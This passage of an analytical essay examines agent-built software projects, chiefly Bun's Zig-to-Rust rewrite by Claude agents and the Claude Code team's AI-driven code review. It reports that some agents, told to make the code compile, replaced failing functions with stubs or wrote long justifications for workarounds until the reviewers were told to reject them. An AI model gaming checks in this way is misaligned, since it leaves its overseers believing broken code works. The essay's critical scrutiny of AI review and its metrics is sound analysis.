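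Lopopolo doesn't report how many defects, reverts or outages there were. His account is good evidence that agents can build a large product that people use every day, but it offers little information about how reliable the product is. He says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests and prepares code for websites. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. Its developers had written 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, and kept finding crashes and memory leaks. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust because the Rust compiler rejects code with many of these errors.

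He estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year. Agents running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 did it in 11 days in May 2026, for about $165,000 at public prices. The change they merged added 1,009,272 lines.

Sumner first spent three hours working with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust, then tried the guide on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, 64 agents worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions, without seeing the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

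They caught some subtle bugs. In one, the code passed a piece of memory to a C library and had it close a connection. The library closes connections slightly later, but Rust would already have freed the memory by then, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust can't check what a C library does with memory.

The new code had about 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked the agents to make it compile, some replaced the functions that had errors with stubs, which are placeholders that compile but don't do what the function is supposed to do. Others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and within hours the agents stopped doing this. He handled most recurring mistakes this way, changing the instructions instead of repairing the code by hand.

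The most important signal was Bun's existing test suite. It was written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made almost 1.4 million checks, counting a check inside a loop each time it ran. In the first full runs, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the change on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped any.

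He read "a lot of the code" next to the original, but not all of it, and he checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the two versions. Checking the reviewers is a sensible use of limited time, but he doesn't report how much he read or how often the reviewers missed something.

### The error that looked like a correct translation

By 8 July, Bun's developers knew of 19 regressions from the rewrite and had fixed them all. One came from a line that agents had translated almost word for word. In simplified form:

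```text
Zig:    assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:   debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

An assertion stops the program if something that should be true is false. This one also calls a function that adds a file to the list Bun uses to update a web page while a programmer edits it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so that call runs in every version of the program.

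Rust's `debug_assert!` runs only in the debug version, which developers use while they work. When they build the release version for users, the compiler removes the assertion and everything inside its brackets, including the call that added the file to the list. Live updates therefore stopped working in the release version for some projects that used React, a popular library for building web pages.

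The Rust compiler accepted the line because it is valid Rust. A reviewer comparing it with the original would see what looks like a faithful translation. Every test of the debug version would pass. A test of the release version would fail only if it used the right kind of React project and changed a file at the right moment. The whole suite passed before the merge, so none of its tests did this on a release version. The total of 1.4 million checks is little guide to which combinations the tests cover.

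A differential test could have found the bug by running the old and new release versions through the same editing session. Static analysis could search the whole codebase for assertions with side effects, but someone has to think of that mistake before writing the rule.

Another regression came from a temporary value that nobody replaced. Bun keeps long file names in blocks of memory, and an agent had set the block size to 64 instead of 2,048, with a comment saying that the number was a stand-in until a later phase of the project. As a result, the maximum number of file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects went over the limit. Searching the code for words such as "stand-in" before release would have taken almost no effort.

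Sumner published the count of nineteen regressions six weeks before the first stable release, when most users hadn't tried the new version. Claude Code had used it since 17 June, but one program uses only part of what Bun can do. This limited use may partly explain why the count seems low, at about one regression for every 41,000 lines of Rust.

### Bun since the merge

Bun's developers kept checking the code after they merged it. By July, Claude had done 11 rounds of security review, and fuzzers had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 pull requests that people reviewed. The developers patched 36 security issues in the week of the merge, according to the changelog *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026). Some of these may have been old bugs from the Zig version.

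Blocks marked `unsafe` made up about 4% of Bun's Rust code in July, or 27,000 of 780,000 lines. Piirainen, a developer who had long used Bun, argues in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* that these blocks undermine the reason for the rewrite. This is partly right, but when Bun was written in Zig, none of its code had Rust's compiler guarantees. Reading the unsafe lines at 400 lines an hour would take about 68 hours, or longer if reviewers also have to study the surrounding code.

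Piirainen's other criticisms concern how the project is run. Sumner had announced Bun 1.4 for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Shortly before the release, the project had more than 5,000 open pull requests. In one month, an automated account made 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. These figures suggest that people could examine only a small part of what the agents produced, though they don't measure the quality of the code. Piirainen also asks whether the same effort could have fixed the Zig version. Nobody has tried, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Rust and how much from months of work by agents.

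The release notes have the same problem. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,900 fixed issues, but it covers everything since version 1.3.0, which came out before the rewrite. It also reports that Claude Code's typical processor use fell from 5.8% to 2.5%, and attributes the drop to changes in memory management that a team could make in any language. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) lists 166 more fixed issues in October. These totals can't be used to update the count of 19, because they mix errors from the rewrite with older bugs and bugs in new features.

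Some evidence comes from people outside Anthropic. The programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found an unreleased version of Bun inside, which supports Sumner's claim that Anthropic had shipped the Rust version. Willison (2026) describes the commands he used. Prisma, which sells database services, had found memory leaks in Bun 1.3 and connections that didn't recover after a machine paused. The Rust version fixed both problems, and Prisma launched a hosting service on it. This is decent evidence about those two faults, because Prisma had seen them under real load.

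A Japanese developer also reported four things that broke after upgrading, in エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026). In one case, a function that used to return all the waiting data now returned one piece at a time, so a program could stop before it had read everything. The developer treats these as changes in Bun's behavior, and nothing in the log shows that the translation caused them.

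Observers disagree about how far the result applies to other projects. Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a team needs an engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it will work. The article quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who thinks Fable is best at hard, focused tasks where success is easy to measure. Willison quotes Paul Dix, who disagrees with people who dismiss the project because the agents had an original to compare against. Dix thinks agents can build and refine very complex software for anyone who can build a way to verify it. Building that verification is the hard part for a new product, which doesn't start with a million existing checks.

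### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The team has handed review over to AI more gradually than OpenAI's team did. The AI reviewer that Anthropic released in March left every approval to a person. By July, it was reviewing some of the less critical code alone, two team members said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026). The owners of the most critical code still reviewed every change to it.

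Cat Wu, one of the two, said that people reviewed everything at first, and that the team stopped requiring human review of certain files once the AI reviewer seemed to catch "100% of the issues" in them. But the team could compare the AI only with issues that people or later incidents had revealed, so the 100% leaves out bugs that everyone missed.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's process in October. Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change before anyone opens a pull request. Automatic tests, an AI code review and a separate security review follow. A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. The team puts many new features behind switches so that it can turn them off quickly, and Anthropic's employees use these features first.

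According to paddo, the changes that always need a person include those to billing, to the software that updates Claude Code and to the automatic tests. The team also turns past incidents into a test for the AI reviewer, and rejects changes to the reviewer that don't raise its score. This is a useful check, but it covers only kinds of failure that have already happened.

AI review has also failed in a way that human review rarely does. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight because agents kept finding problems and changing the code. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) adds that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

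The growing number of code changes helps explain the pressure to reduce human review. Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, went from about 2,500 changes a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, well above what Sadowski and colleagues reported for all of Google. The Claude Code team wants most of its pull requests to involve at most one person, who can be the author. It watches reverts and incidents to check that saving time on review doesn't create more work later.

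### Other reasons the revert share could fall

From June to September, the team more than doubled the number of pull requests it merged, while the share it reverted fell by more than 40%. Better review may have caused the drop, but several other things changed over the same period.

The agents may have written better code. In July, Wu called Fable "a totally different step change improvement" on earlier models. Carlini's project shows how much a new model can matter. He had used the compiler as a benchmark for the whole Claude 4 series. Opus 4.5 could write one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. The next version, Opus 4.6, could write one that compiled Linux. Carlini had also improved his tests, so the new model may not account for all of the improvement.

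The mix of changes may have become easier, too. By July, a Claude assistant in the company's chat channels was landing 65% of the product team's pull requests, and the team often used it to fix reported bugs without anyone having to start the work. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 20, or 2%. Suppose that in September it reverted 20 of another 1,000 pull requests of the same kind, and four of 1,200 small fixes. The revert share would fall to about 1.1%, a drop of 45%, even though the original kind of work was no safer.

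The team may also have become less likely to use reverts. If a new feature causes trouble, an engineer can switch it off or repair it with another change, and neither counts as a revert. Both are often better for users than a revert, but they make the revert share a less complete record of what went wrong. This matters especially when the team uses that share to decide how much human review it can drop.

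Anthropic could separate some of these explanations by looking at another of its product teams that had the same models but kept its old review process. A similar fall in reverts there would suggest that the models caused the fall. The Claude Code team could measure the value of human approval more directly by running the randomised test that Meta didn't run for RADAR, in which a person would review randomly chosen changes that need no approver.

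### What each project could check its code against

The four projects differed a great deal in how much they could compare their code with something that already existed:

| | C compiler | OpenAI's product | Bun | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Two weeks | Five months | 11 days | June to September 2026 |
| Amount | 100,000 lines | About a million lines | Over a million lines added | Merged pull requests more than doubled |
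| People | One researcher | Three engineers, later seven | One engineer directing the agents | A product team |
| Human review before merge | Agents merged their own work | Optional | One engineer read part of the code | None, one or two approvers, depending on risk |
| Existing reference | GCC and public test suites | None at the start | The Zig version and its tests | Earlier versions, tests and past incidents |
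| Other main signals | Automatic tests of new changes | Structural rules, AI review, use by employees | Two AI reviewers, later fuzzing and security review | AI review, risk tiers, staged release |
| Known problems | Slow output, invalid programs accepted, some jobs left to GCC | Poor patterns spread; no defect count | 19 regressions by 8 July | Some changes reverted, but a falling share |
| Main source | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic, with outside users and critics | Anthropic |

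Bun had the most complete reference, because almost any difference in behaviour between the Zig and Rust versions was a mistake. Carlini's agents could use GCC to check whether a compiled program should work, but not to decide how to organise the compiler. Earlier versions of Claude Code are a reference for what should keep working, but not for whether a new feature is right. OpenAI's team had to turn users' comments into requirements as it went along.

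The projects with better references to check their programs against also published more about what went wrong. The lack of a defect count for OpenAI's product doesn't mean it had fewer bugs, because wrong behavior is harder to notice without a reference.

### When nobody understands the whole program

A programmer with a "mental model" of a codebase knows how its parts fit together well enough to predict what a change will do. *Agentic Code Review* points out that teams used to build a shared model as a side effect of reading each other's changes. InfoQ reports that nobody on the Claude Code team keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

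Even when people wrote all the code, hardly anyone could have known every part of a million-line program. But for most parts, somebody on the team had written the code or reviewed it closely, and colleagues could ask that person. When agents write and review a part, there may be nobody to ask. This matters most when something fails in a way that no test or document covered, because someone then has to work out how the program behaves while customers wait.

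The four projects dealt with this differently. Sumner asked for a close translation partly so that his team could still maintain the code, and he says that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. That advantage will shrink as agents restructure the code. OpenAI's team put its knowledge in the repository, with a short guide that points agents to design documents, plans and quality grades. Carlini's agents kept progress notes because each session began with no memory of earlier work. The Claude Code team relies on human owners for its most critical code.

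Written knowledge helps an agent that can read all of it quickly, but it may not help a tired engineer at three in the morning. It can also be wrong. OpenAI's automatic checks can detect broken links between documents, and an agent looks for descriptions that no longer match the code. But if that agent misunderstands the code in the same way as the agent that wrote the description, it will miss the error.

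None of the four accounts measures how well people understand the code. A team could measure this by planting a fault in a test copy of the product and timing how long its engineers take to find the cause, first with agents' help and then without. If they succeed only with that help, the team depends on agents for emergencies as well as new features, and should know that before an emergency happens.

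### The failures nobody writes about

Companies rarely publish accounts of projects they abandoned. This publication bias matters a great deal for case reports. Suppose 50 teams try to build a large program with agents, ten succeed, and four of those write about it. Readers see four successes and no failures, although 40 teams failed. The four accounts would look the same if 45 teams had succeeded.

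Bun's rewrite came close to being one of the failures missing from these reports. Days before the merge, Sumner said there was "a very high chance all this code gets thrown out" (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI*). If he had thrown it out, he would have had much less reason to write a long post about the method. Carlini mentions that earlier models could barely produce a working compiler, but gives those attempts only a few sentences in a report about a success.

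Each author also chooses what to count. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write by hand, but doesn't give a bug count. Sumner's account is more useful because he lists specific regressions and links to the fixes, so critics can check them. Bun is also open source, so outsiders can run the code and read its history, which they can't do with OpenAI's internal product.

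A single success can show that a project is possible. Carlini's project settled a reasonable doubt about whether agents could write a compiler able to build Linux. But these reports give little evidence of how often a team should expect the same result. To estimate that, companies would have to announce such projects and the measures they will report before starting, then publish the results however they turn out.
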